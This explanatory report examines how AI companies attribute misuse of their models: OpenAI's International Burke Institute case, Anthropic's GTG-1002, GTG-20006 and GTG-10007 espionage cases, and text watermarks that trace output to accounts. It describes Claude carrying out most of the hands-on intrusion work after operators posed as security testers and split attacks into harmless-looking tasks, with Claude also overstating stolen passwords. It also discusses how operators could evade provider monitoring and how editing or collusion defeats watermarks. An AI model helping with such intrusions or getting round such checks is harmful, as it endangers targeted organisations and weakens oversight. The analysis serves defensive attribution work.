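| Request | Covert accounts that make it | Other accounts that make it | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the account is covert |
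|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the English sound natural | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| Hide that the writer is Russian | 30% | 1% | 30 | 77% |

The request is better evidence of deception than of location. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) points out that Israel has a large Russian-speaking immigrant population, and a Russian speaker in Tel Aviv might also prompt in Russian and prefer not to sound Russian. The use of VPNs slightly favors Russia as the location, since someone there needs one to reach ChatGPT and someone in Israel does not, but many people use VPNs for privacy. OpenAI must have had some reason to favor Russia, perhaps a phone number or a connection made while a VPN was off, but it has not published one.

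### If the operators had staged their prompts

Operators who expected OpenAI to read their prompts could have written them in Hebrew and left out the request to hide anything. OpenAI would then have had much less reason to suspect Russians. Some evidence would probably have survived, because a few of the requests served a practical need, such as letting somebody read about the Telegram channels in Russian. Asking for those summaries in Hebrew would have preserved the disguise, but the operators would have had to translate them elsewhere. The mistakes on the website would also have remained.

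Another group could have written the prompts in Russian to frame Russians. Nothing OpenAI published rules this out, but the plan would have been odd. Only OpenAI could see the prompts, so the plan depended on the company noticing them and publishing what it found. The impostors would also have been promoting the views of the country they wanted to discredit, on channels with thousands of followers.

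Publishing the clue makes both kinds of staging more likely. Suppose that 90 percent of operators in Russia prompt in Russian, and 10 percent of operators elsewhere do. Russian prompts then multiply the odds that an operator is in Russia by 9, and prompts in another language divide them by 9. Now suppose that, after reading OpenAI's findings, half of the operators in Russia who used Russian switch to another language, and 5 percent of the operators elsewhere who did not use Russian start to, hoping that Russians will get the blame. Russian is now used by 45 percent of operators in Russia and 14.5 percent of those elsewhere, so Russian prompts multiply the odds by only about 3. Prompts in another language lower the odds by only about a third, so a provider should no longer treat them as a good sign that the operator is outside Russia.

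### If they had used a model on their own machines

Anyone can download a capable language model and run it without its developer seeing the prompts. If the operators had rewritten their comments this way, OpenAI would have had no Russian prompts for those comments, no request to hide their origin and no outputs to match with the posts. The investigation might never have begun, because it started with AI-generated posts on social media.

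If they had moved only the rewriting, OpenAI would still have had the logos and the Russian summaries. Operators already divide their work this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly disrupted groups that appeared to use several AI models, in which case each provider sees only part of the work.

Social media companies have evidence that does not depend on where a text was written. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that detection based on behaviour and technical signals is designed to work however convincing AI-generated content becomes. Meta removed related accounts in this case, but only after reviewing information from OpenAI, according to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, so it is unclear whether Meta would have found them alone. For the same reason, Meta's findings are not fully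 independent confirmation of OpenAI's, although Meta could check the tip against its own records. Meta also found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites, which OpenAI could not have learned from promotional prompts.

The website would have looked the same whichever model the operators used. An investigator could still have shown that the institute copied articles and misled its readers, but would have had little evidence that anyone in Russia was promoting it. The investigator could reasonably have concluded that a few Russian-speaking Israelis ran a dishonest website.

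### Location, control and the Russian state

News reports often combined three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | OpenAI's position | Evidence published by others |
|---|---|---|
| The ChatGPT accounts were in Russia | "Very likely" | Little that is independent of OpenAI |
| The operators controlled the institute | Unable to determine the relationship | Ties between the institute and people in Israel |
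| The Russian state was behind the campaign | Not claimed | A similar plan in a Russian contractor's leaked files |

OpenAI does not attach a percentage to "very likely", and elsewhere in the same publication it refers without qualification to "the operators in Russia". In a comparable case, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) uses a weaker term, saying that accounts which prompted in Simplified Chinese "likely" originated in China. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) goes further towards naming an operator, describing activity from Russia that appeared consistent with the work of a marketing company. OpenAI does not suggest an employer for the IBI operators.

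OpenAI's wording is less consistent about who controlled the institute. It says it cannot determine how the operators, the institute and several people in Israel were related. But it also calls the institute the apparent core of the operation and refers to the infrastructure the operation "had built". A reader could easily conclude from this that the operators had created the institute. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation* reported that OpenAI had determined IBI to be part of a Russian propaganda operation. Ynet's *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank*, by contrast, noted that a campaign in Russia can promote an institute without Moscow having created or controlled it.

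Combining the claims also makes an error more likely. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the accounts were in Russia. If they were, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the operators controlled the institute, and if that is also true, a 70 percent chance that the state directed the operators. Each claim is more likely than not, but the probability that all three are true is about 38 percent.

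### The institute's ties in Israel

The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) reports that the institute was registered as a nonprofit in Israel in July 2025, which makes it Israeli in at least a legal sense. This is consistent with OpenAI's findings, because people in Russia can promote or control an organisation registered in Israel.

IBI's website asked for donations to an Israeli bank account that also belonged to Dor Moria, a registered organisation supporting Russian-speaking immigrants. Israelinfo's *OpenAI вскрыла фальшивый «израильский институт», созданный в России* attributes this finding to Le Monde, which also reported that several people who promoted IBI came from Russia, lived in Israel and had taken part in Dor Moria's events. The account is good evidence of a link between the two organisations because, although anyone can publish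 another group's account number, the donations would go to that group, not to an impostor.

The evidence linking Dor Moria to Moscow is weaker. Ynet cites a Der Spiegel report of alleged ties between Dor Moria and the Russian foreign ministry, and says that neither Dor Moria nor IBI answered requests for comment. A summary of The Insider's investigation, NEWSru.co.il's *The Insider раскрыл подробности российской кампании дезинформации в Израиле* (2026), says that one of IBI's founders is also connected with Dor Moria. It adds that Israeli politicians took part in Dor Moria's events, but that the investigation offers no evidence that they knew of any Russian campaign.

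People can represent such an organisation without knowing who is behind it. In October 2026 OpenAI disrupted a Russian group that ran a fake Latin American think tank. The group used people who did not know they were helping a Russian operation, according to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Speaking for IBI at a conference would therefore be weak evidence that someone knew about the operators in Russia.

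### The institute's reply

In an unsigned statement, IBI rejected Le Monde's description of it as a "real-fake Israeli think tank". It said it had chosen Tel Aviv deliberately, as "a natural setting for independent thought". It also argued that when third parties cite its work, this does not show any cooperation or common purpose (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

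This is generally right, since any campaign can share a genuine institute's articles without asking. But it does not explain why text generated by the banned accounts appeared on social media accounts with the institute's own name and logo. Either the operators had access to IBI's accounts, or they supplied text to someone who did, or the accounts were imitations. OpenAI calls the accounts official but does not say how it knows. If an archived copy of IBI's website links to them, that could help confirm it. Even then, the institute might have hired a marketing firm without knowing where the firm's staff worked.

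Other parts of the institute's reply are less credible. It described its library as having "full source attribution", but after OpenAI published its findings, the institute's website changed the credit on the migration article from Howell to Hooper. Brandt notes that the reply did not mention UNICEF, which had denied being a partner. The UN, UNESCO, the World Bank and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute later told The Insider that they had never worked with the institute either. Its list also included at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, where Brandt works, who had never heard of the institute. This casts doubt on the institute's honesty, but false claims of partnership are not evidence of Russian control.

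### A plan for an Israeli think tank

The best published evidence of a link to the Russian state is a document from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm under American and European sanctions for influence operations. VSquare reports that leaked files implicate the agency and Russia's Presidential Administration in such operations. Lyndell and Aronov found that the SDA had targeted Israel since at least early 2023, partly with material attacking Ukraine's government.

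Šlerka obtained an SDA plan for a think tank in Israel. According to its metadata, the document was created on 28 December 2024, eight weeks before IBI's web domain was registered. SDA wanted the founders to be Israeli citizens with political science degrees, and it wanted research that it could send to Western media and cite in later publications. IBI closely matches the plan's general idea.

But Šlerka found no evidence that the SDA ran the institute and no overlap in their technical infrastructure. The agency may have used separate servers, passed the idea to another contractor, or never acted on it. Even if it did create IBI, the ChatGPT operators might have worked for someone else. Records of payments to the founders or the operators would be more informative than another document describing a similar plan.

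The Insider's investigation appeared on 22 October 2026. Within hours, IBI's website had become a parody catalogue of boxer shorts, modelled by a man with the face of the SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze. Each post carried a mock signature from a pro-Kremlin news site. The Insider does not identify who made the changes. They could have taken the connection to Gambashidze from the investigation, so the parody adds nothing to the evidence against the SDA. Checking the copied articles now requires an archived version of the site.

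## GTG-1002: a company names a state, and outsiders ask for the evidence

OpenAI traced the promoters of the International Burke Institute to Russia but did not accuse the Russian state. Anthropic had gone further in November 2025, when it blamed an espionage campaign on a Chinese state-sponsored group. It described at length how the group had used its model Claude, but did not explain what connected the group to China.

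### What Anthropic found

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for letting Claude write software and run commands. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators, whom it labelled GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

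Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude also claimed to have stolen passwords that turned out not to work, which made the operators' job harder.

Anthropic said in the announcement accompanying its full account that it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The full account states this as fact, without a level of confidence. Neither document defines "high confidence". American intelligence agencies use the phrase to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, not how probable the judgement is. Britain's assessment of the Olympics attack was easier to interpret because it gave a probability of at least 95 percent.

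Some of the conduct that Anthropic described would suit a state, but each item has other explanations. The explanations below are inferred.

| What Anthropic described | Who else might do it |
|---|---|
| Attacks on large companies and government agencies | Criminals looking for data to sell |
| Sorting stolen data by its intelligence value | Extortionists looking for the most damaging files |
| Apparently handing over access to other teams | Criminals who sell access to networks |
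| Professional coordination of several intrusions at once | A few people with well-designed software |
| Heavy use of free security-testing tools | Anyone |

Nothing in the table points to China in particular. Anthropic presumably had other evidence, such as the language of the prompts, the operators' working hours or servers known from earlier Chinese operations, but it did not mention any.

### Two complaints about the missing evidence

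Security researchers soon objected that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as network addresses, domain names and the hashes of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their records. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, suspected that indicators would have shown the attackers using ordinary tools that existing defences could already detect. Others asked how Anthropic knew the group was Chinese. China's embassy in Washington denied that China was involved.

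Publishing indicators would have answered only part of this criticism. Other companies could have used them to check whether GTG-1002 had broken into their networks. But a network address may belong to a rented server, so a list of addresses would have done little to identify the group's sponsor. To assess the accusation against China, outsiders needed to know what kind of evidence it was based on.

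Anthropic did not explain the omission, but it may have had good reasons. As with the distillation campaigns, publication could have exposed private data and taught the culprits what to change. It might also have interfered with a government investigation. Indicators may have been less useful than usual because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and hashes of those tools would also match copies on the computers of honest security testers.

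None of these reasons would have prevented Anthropic from naming the types of evidence behind the link to China. It did so three months later for the distillation campaigns, listing payment methods, timing and request metadata. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, which presented Claude as powerful and recommended AI for cyber defence. This interest doesn't make the attribution wrong, but it makes an outside check more valuable.

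MITRE and Kaspersky have since repeated Anthropic's findings, but neither provides independent evidence for them. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, cites Anthropic for what the attackers did. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) summarises Anthropic's findings but calls GTG-1002 a "Chinese-speaking group", a narrower claim than state sponsorship.

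### GTG-20006 and the link to Midnight Blizzard

In September 2026 Anthropic published much more about a group it calls GTG-20006, which had used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic named the group's malware and gave the alias of a Russian-speaking operator, "JackPoterz". It also published indicators of compromise (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

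Anthropic worded this attribution more cautiously than the one for GTG-1002. It said the attribution was "consistent with public reporting" that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29. The American and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

Some of that public reporting came from Microsoft (2026), which had described part of the same operation in July. The attackers had tampered with the Wi-Fi systems of hotels and similar venues so that they could redirect connected guests to fake update or sign-in pages. Microsoft published four domain names, six network addresses and two file hashes, with the date it first saw each.

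Details in the two accounts suggest both companies saw the same operation. Anthropic lists malware called CloudSyncSvc, while Microsoft describes malware that installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service". Both also describe malware that stops a victim's security software from updating. But the companies had worked together, so they may have exchanged some of these details before publishing.

The case against the SVR has several steps, and each needs its own evidence. Investigators can use the indicators to connect a newly found intrusion to this operation. Microsoft connects the operation to Midnight Blizzard through similarities to earlier campaigns, including the choice of victims, the way the attackers extracted email, and a phishing method that tricks people into approving the attacker's sign-in. Governments connect Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, and publishing more network addresses would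 not strengthen that connection.

Analysts could also agree that Russia was responsible but disagree about which agency, as they did over WhisperGate. CPO Magazine reports that the security firm ReliaQuest had described a similar hotel campaign linked to APT28, a group in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Microsoft acknowledged some resemblance to a GRU operation it had exposed in April, but still attributed the activity to Midnight Blizzard.

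A later discovery adds a little support for the link. In November the French security firm Sekoia attributed a series of phone attacks to APT29 (The Hacker News, *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits*, 2026). The attackers used DarkSword, an iPhone exploit kit that Anthropic also found in GTG-20006's toolkit. But different groups can use the same kit, and the press had been describing DarkSword since March.

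### Wording that claims less

Google was even more cautious about attribution in November 2026, when it described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the analysts named no group or state. They called the hackers "Russian-speaking" because of Russian comments in the code.

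Such comments are easy to fake, since a model can write a whole program with Russian comments from one instruction. But one comment was an instruction for the program's user to enter API keys in a configuration file and not in a chat, which suggests that somebody expected the user to read Russian. Even if the comments are genuine, they aren't evidence of the hackers' nationality or employer.

Companies also use terms that leave the strength of a group's link to a state unclear. SecurityWeek reports that Google described another group, UNC6508, as "PRC-nexus", meaning it has some connection with the People's Republic of China. The connection could be anything from employment to a shared supplier.

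| Case | What the company claimed | Main public basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | A Chinese state-sponsored group, with high confidence | None stated |
| GTG-20006 | Consistent with reports of a link to Midnight Blizzard | Methods, targets, a Russian speaker, another company's findings |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers, likely living in Changsha | Two operators' studies, one operator's job history |
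| Google's automated attack | Russian speakers | Comments in the code |

Anthropic published the least evidence for its boldest claim. It may have had better private evidence for that claim than for the others, but readers cannot tell.

### Why skill has lost value as a clue

Anthropic now says that an attack's sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Investigators had long treated sophisticated attacks as a sign of state sponsorship and crude ones as the work of amateurs or petty criminals, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

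Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of state campaigns and 3 percent of other campaigns were highly skilled before AI, a likelihood ratio of 20. If states ran one campaign in ten, a highly skilled campaign had about a 69 percent chance of being a state's. Now suppose AI raises the figures to 80 percent for states and 40 percent for everyone else. The ratio falls to 2 and the probability to about 18 percent, even though state campaigns have also become more skilled.

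In Anthropic's GTG-10007 case, for example, the group targeted roughly fifty organisations, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month. Anthropic traced the activity to Chinese speakers who included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another, QiAnXin. A few years ago, an analyst might reasonably have attributed the same activity to a large state unit.

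This does not rule out a state sponsor. Anthropic names no sponsor, but it calls the operation espionage and says the automated collection matched the priorities of state intelligence. A student can also work for a government contractor. But the operators' hands-on intrusions all targeted victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence team and less odd for students practising. In one passage CyberScoop credits the work to "two Chinese undergraduates", but Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates.

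AI affects other traditional clues as well. The judgements below are inferred from Anthropic's cases.

| Older inference | How well it holds up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled work suggests a state | Much weaker | A model can supply the skill |
| A large, fast campaign suggests many staff | Much weaker | People did only 10 to 20 percent of GTG-1002's work |
| Hours of activity suggest a time zone | Weaker | GTG-10007's agents kept working while their owners were away |
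| Similar code suggests the same author | Weaker | Strangers can get similar code from one model, and GTG-20006's agents kept rewriting theirs |
| The choice of target suggests a motive | Mostly unchanged | AI makes attacks cheaper but does not give anyone a reason to want drone designs |
| Access to a group's private servers or keys suggests membership | Unchanged | The servers and keys stay private unless someone steals them |
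| Personal details identify people | Unchanged | Operators still look for jobs and reuse aliases |

The second row undermines Porter's advice to study how many people an operation needed, because one person with AI agents can now work at the pace of a team, even without intending to deceive anyone. Hours of activity are still useful for studying the moments when a person stepped in, such as GTG-1002's approvals.

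A political target is also weaker evidence of a government attack than it used to be. When an attack required a skilled team, few people could act on a political grudge, but the French-speaking hacktivist GTG-50029, working alone, attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. GTG-20006's targets are stronger evidence because the group combined them over months. It read former Ukrainian officials' messages, copied the mailboxes of drone-parts makers and spent days taking apart a drone's vision software.

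### The 832 banned accounts

The largest published collection of AI misuse cases comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE's catalogue of techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's profile, how much the model helped and the actual or possible damage.

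Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, so differences in skill account for roughly 8 percent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other components. GTG-1002 scored 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues conclude that it stood out for how its software chained the techniques together.

This supports the view that skill is a poor guide to danger. It doesn't test whether skill is a poor guide to identity, because the dataset doesn't compare confirmed state operators with confirmed criminals. The correlation may also be misleadingly low, because the most skilled and dangerous operators may avoid detection and so be missing from the data.

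An account had to pass three filters to enter the dataset. Anthropic's classifiers or investigators had to notice it, the company had to decide to ban it, and staff had to know enough about its activity to identify the techniques. The 832 accounts therefore cannot reveal how many others Anthropic missed, or how often it blamed the wrong person. Suppose, for simplicity, that they were the only accounts Anthropic banned. Both of these invented situations would produce the same dataset:

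| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Account holders who misused Claude | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Banned and responsible | 800 | 500 |
| Banned but not responsible | 32 | 332 |
| Responsible but missed | 200 | 9,500 |

In situation A, Anthropic catches 80 percent of the culprits, and 96 percent of its bans hit the right person. In situation B, it catches 5 percent of the culprits, and about 60 percent of its bans hit the right person. The dataset can't rule out situation B, though nothing suggests it is close to the truth. Martin notes that Anthropic's September account also lacked overall figures for how much misuse the company detects.

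Most of the 832 accounts probably carried malicious requests, since staff could describe the activity in detail. It is less certain who made them, because a stolen account would look just as malicious. Guru and colleagues also use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, so if one operator held five of the accounts, that operator is counted as five actors.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The DEF CON study avoided these problems because its researchers had the true label for every attack. A provider could get some true labels by hiring testers to misuse accounts in disguise, and then check whether its investigators identify them.

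### What outside confirmation exists

No company's account of these cases reports a conviction or a court's finding about who was responsible. Outside evidence exists for some of them, though little of it is fully independent:

| Case | Outside evidence | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | A lawsuit that names four people | The complaint is one side's account |
| International Burke Institute | Meta found related accounts | It looked after a tip from OpenAI |
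| Chinese distillation campaigns | An advisory from three US agencies | The agencies may have used Anthropic's evidence |
| GTG-20006 | Microsoft observed the hotel attacks | It worked with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| GTG-1002 | None published | Later accounts repeat Anthropic's |

The GTG-20006 evidence is probably the best of these, because the two companies could see different things. Anthropic had the operators' prompts, while Microsoft could observe infected computers and suspicious sign-ins.

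Even partial dependence can remove most of the value of a second opinion. Suppose a company names a certain group 80 percent of the time when the group is responsible and 5 percent of the time when it isn't. One company's attribution then has a likelihood ratio of 16, and two independent attributions have a combined ratio of 256. But suppose the second company adopts the first one's conclusion half the time and otherwise judges independently. Once the first has named the group, the second agrees 90 percent of the time if the group is responsible and 52.5 percent of the time if it isn't. The second attribution then has a ratio of only about 1.7, which brings the combined ratio to about 27.

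A company could limit this problem by recording its own conclusion before reading its partner's and by saying which observations it made itself. Microsoft's dates help a little, since they show when it first saw each indicator, but not when it first suspected Midnight Blizzard.

### The false flag as a defence

Without ground truth, an accused government can always claim that someone framed it. China did this over Volt Typhoon, a group that the United States and its allies had accused of breaking into American critical infrastructure for the Chinese state. In April 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang called Dark Power. It accused American intelligence agencies of inventing the link to China to get more money from Congress, and repeated the accusation in July and October.

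The claim about Dark Power was specific enough to check. The centre argued that network addresses connected to Volt Typhoon's malware also appeared in a security firm's study of the gang. But unrelated hackers often rent or hijack the same servers, so shared addresses can easily lead analysts to mistake two groups for one. Even if Volt Typhoon's hackers had been criminals, that would have shown that the American attribution was wrong, not that anyone had invented it.

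In October the centre pointed to Marble, a CIA program that WikiLeaks had published in 2017. Marble disguises the text inside malware, and its code included examples in Chinese, Russian and other languages. The program is evidence that an American agency had a tool suited to planting false clues. But it has little bearing on Volt Typhoon, which mostly used administrative tools already on its victims' computers and so left little text of its own to disguise.

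A claim of forgery is an attractive defence because every clue against the accused seems to support it, but such clues usually make forgery only slightly more likely. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent probability that China carried out an attack, 1 percent that an American agency staged it to look Chinese, and 49 percent that someone else did it. The analyst then finds a Chinese-language clue that would appear in 60 percent of Chinese attacks, 90 percent of American forgeries and 1 percent of other attacks. The probability of a forgery rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent, while the probability that China did it rises to about 96 percent. To make forgery the likelier explanation, China's defenders would need evidence that fits a forgery far better than a genuine attack.

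The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the Volt Typhoon attacks at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. According to the newspaper, the remarks were ambiguous, but most of the Americans present took them as an admission. This account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, so it is much weaker evidence than a confession.

The Chinese centre based its argument about Dark Power on indicators that its opponents and a security firm had published. Publishing evidence gives an accused government material for a rebuttal, but it also lets outsiders check that rebuttal. No addresses or files were published for GTG-1002, so China had none to dispute and outsiders couldn't use them to test its denial.

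## Watermarks that tie a text to an account

Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 began with suspicious activity on its own service, but sometimes an investigator has only a piece of text. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives the example of a bot that uses ChatGPT to write romance-scam messages. The victims won't check whether a model wrote the messages, and if one messaging platform bans the bot, the scammer can move to another. Once the scam is discovered, the police may have hundreds of messages but not know which account requested them.

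A provider can try to trace a text to an account by searching its stored outputs for a match. If it added watermarks when generating its outputs, it can also check the text for one that carries an account identifier. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words.

### Searching stored outputs

A search for the whole text fails if someone has changed a single word. A more tolerant search splits the text into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and looks for stored outputs that share many of them. A 200-word message contains 193 runs. If someone replaces one word in four at random, each run has about a 10 percent chance of surviving (0.75 to the eighth power), so about 19 remain. Unrelated texts seldom share even a few unusual eight-word runs, so 19 matches would usually be enough to find the original. A translation or complete rewrite would leave almost none.

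The search also works only if the provider still has the text. A romance scam can last for months, so with a retention limit like Azure's 30 days, the provider could have deleted the first messages by the time a victim reports the scam.

A match can also lead to the wrong person. Someone who receives a scam message might paste it into ChatGPT to ask whether it is genuine, and the answer might quote it. The search would then find both the victim's account and the scammer's. Timing can separate them, because the scammer's copy must have been generated before the message was sent and the victim's after it arrived.

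Watermarks could remove the need for a large archive of customers' texts. *SAEMark* (2025), which proposes a way to identify users by watermark, describes its focus as attribution without storing sensitive content.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", which "overcast" or "grey" could continue equally well. Watermarking uses a secret key and the preceding few words to make such choices. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check whether the text's word choices match it.

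A simplified version works like this:

1. Before each token, the software combines the key with the last few words and uses the result to divide all possible tokens into a green half and a red half. The division changes with the words.
2. Where the model has a real choice, it picks green tokens somewhat more often than it otherwise would.
3. To check a text, a detector recreates the divisions and counts the green tokens.

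An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A marked text of that length might contain 130, which only about one in 70,000 unmarked texts would reach. A 20-token text with the same proportion, 13 green tokens, would be weak evidence of a watermark, because 13 percent of unmarked texts that short contain at least 13.

Commercial methods are less crude. According to OpenAI's help page about provenance signals, its method, textGrain, prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the model's original ones, and the key selects which set to use. The detector still looks for more agreement with the key than chance would produce. These methods can only mark text where the model has a choice of what to write. After "2 + 2 =" the model has to write "4", so mathematics and computer code carry much weaker marks than ordinary prose.

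Editing weakens the mark too. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own test results. With a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones. After a quarter of the words had changed, the detection rate fell to 17 percent. A search of stored outputs should find a match more often after that much editing, provided the original is still stored.

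| | Search of stored outputs | Watermark with an account identifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A stored copy of the output | A mark added when the model wrote the text |
| Text from two years ago | Usually fails | Works if the provider kept the key |
| A quarter of the words changed | Probably works | Often fails |
| Translation by other software | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| What it finds | The request, with its time and perhaps its prompt | The account only |

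### From a mark to an account number

The watermark described so far shows only that a particular company's model probably worked on the text. To identify the account, the provider could give each account its own key and test the text with every key. Cohen and colleagues reject this as too slow, since ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users when they wrote. Testing every key would also produce false matches, because each additional key is another chance for an innocent account to match. The table shows how many innocent accounts would match one text on average.

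| Accounts tested | 1 in 100 match by chance | 1 in 100,000 match by chance | 1 in a billion match by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 180 million | 1.8 million | 1,800 | 0.18 |

If each innocent account has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching a text, about ten innocent accounts in a pool of a million would match alongside the right one. An investigator who picked one of the matches at random would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. A stricter test reduces this risk but needs more text. If 65 percent of a marked text's tokens are green, about 60 tokens are enough for half of all marked texts to pass a test with a 1 percent false alarm rate. To keep the expected number of false matches among 180 million accounts to 0.01, the provider would need about 460 tokens, even if nobody had edited the text.

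Cohen and colleagues instead write an account number into the text in binary. For each digit of the number, the provider creates two keys, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. Suppose an account's number is 101. The model writes in blocks, each long enough to carry a detectable mark. For every block, the software picks one of the three digits at random and marks the block with the key for that digit's value. To read the number back, the detector tests the text for all six keys. It finds the "1" key for the first digit, the "0" key for the second and the "1" key for the third. If no block carried the second digit, the detector reads 1, blank, 1.

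Twenty-eight digits are enough to number 180 million accounts, so the detector tests 56 keys instead of 180 million. But this method needs a lot of text. Because the software picks digits at random, it takes about 290 blocks to cover all 28 with 99.9 percent confidence. If each block took 100 tokens, that would be 29,000 tokens, or roughly 22,000 words. A long romance scam might produce that much, and the blocks can come from different conversations, but a phishing email never would. Even if no digit were repeated, the detector would need 28 blocks, or 2,800 tokens.

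*Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) tries to make identifiers work in shorter texts. It converts each identifier into a longer codeword and adds it token by token, and it describes both the practicality and the limitations of this approach. Longer codewords can help prevent false accusations, but they take more text to write. Twenty-eight binary digits can express 268 million numbers, so if 180 million are in use, a garbled reading would point to a real account about two times out of three. With 48 digits, fewer than one possible number in a million would belong to anyone.

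### Framing as a formal property

Garbled readings are accidental, but users might also combine their texts to produce someone else's identifier. Boneh and Shaw studied this problem for software, documents, music and video in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*. A distributor hides a different codeword in each customer's copy to trace an unauthorised copy to the customer who leaked it. But two customers can compare their copies and alter the codeword wherever the copies differ, though they can't detect the parts of it that are the same in both.

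A group of users can make words by taking each digit from any member's codeword. Cohen and colleagues call the set of all such words the group's feasible set. A fingerprinting code is secure against *c* colluders if, whenever a group of up to *c* users produces a word in its feasible set, the tracing procedure names at least one of them and nobody outside the group, except with negligible probability. Framing means producing a word that leads the procedure to name someone outside the group.

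Take three users, A, B and C, and two possible codes:

| User | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 00 | 100 |
| B | 11 | 010 |
| C | 01 | 001 |

With the first code, A and B can frame C by taking the first digit from A's copy and the second from B's, which gives C's codeword, 01. They can't do this with the second code, because both have a 0 in the third position and C has a 1. No other pair can frame the third user either. Cryptographers call such a code frameproof.

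A code that prevents framing does not always let the distributor identify a guilty user. With the second code, any two of A, B and C can produce 000, so the distributor knows that somebody combined copies, but accusing any one of them might be wrong.

No fixed code for three users avoids this problem. If a word has, at each position, the digit that at least two of the three users share, any pair could have made it, because every pair includes someone with that digit. Practical codes therefore use randomly chosen codewords that the provider keeps secret. Two colluders then have to guess the third user's digits, and the definition allows a negligible chance of error because they might guess correctly.

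### What the proof promises

Cohen and colleagues designed a scheme in which each account's number is a codeword from a fingerprinting code. Its guarantee covers up to *c* colluding accounts, whose holders may query the model as often as they like, adjust their prompts, and edit and combine the answers. If the final text still approximates enough blocks of the model's writing, the provider can trace it to at least one of the colluding accounts, and to no account outside the group, except with negligible probability.

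Earlier proofs covered only a single answer to a single prompt. To show why that is not enough, Cohen and colleagues describe a watermark that switches off whenever the prompt contains marked text. It would satisfy the earlier definition, but a user could remove the mark by giving the model its own answer back.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The underlying yes-or-no watermark is undetectable, meaning that no attacker with realistic computing power can tell marked answers from unmarked ones. Without this, Cohen and colleagues can prove only weaker results.
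- The provider keeps its keys secret.
- At most *c* accounts collude. The amount of text needed grows faster than the square of *c*, so raising the limit from five to ten accounts makes it about eight times longer.
- The model had enough freedom in its wording, and enough of its blocks survived editing. Below that amount, the guarantee does not rule out false accusations, so a provider should name nobody when too many digits are blank.
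- The colluders see only answers that the model wrote for their own accounts.

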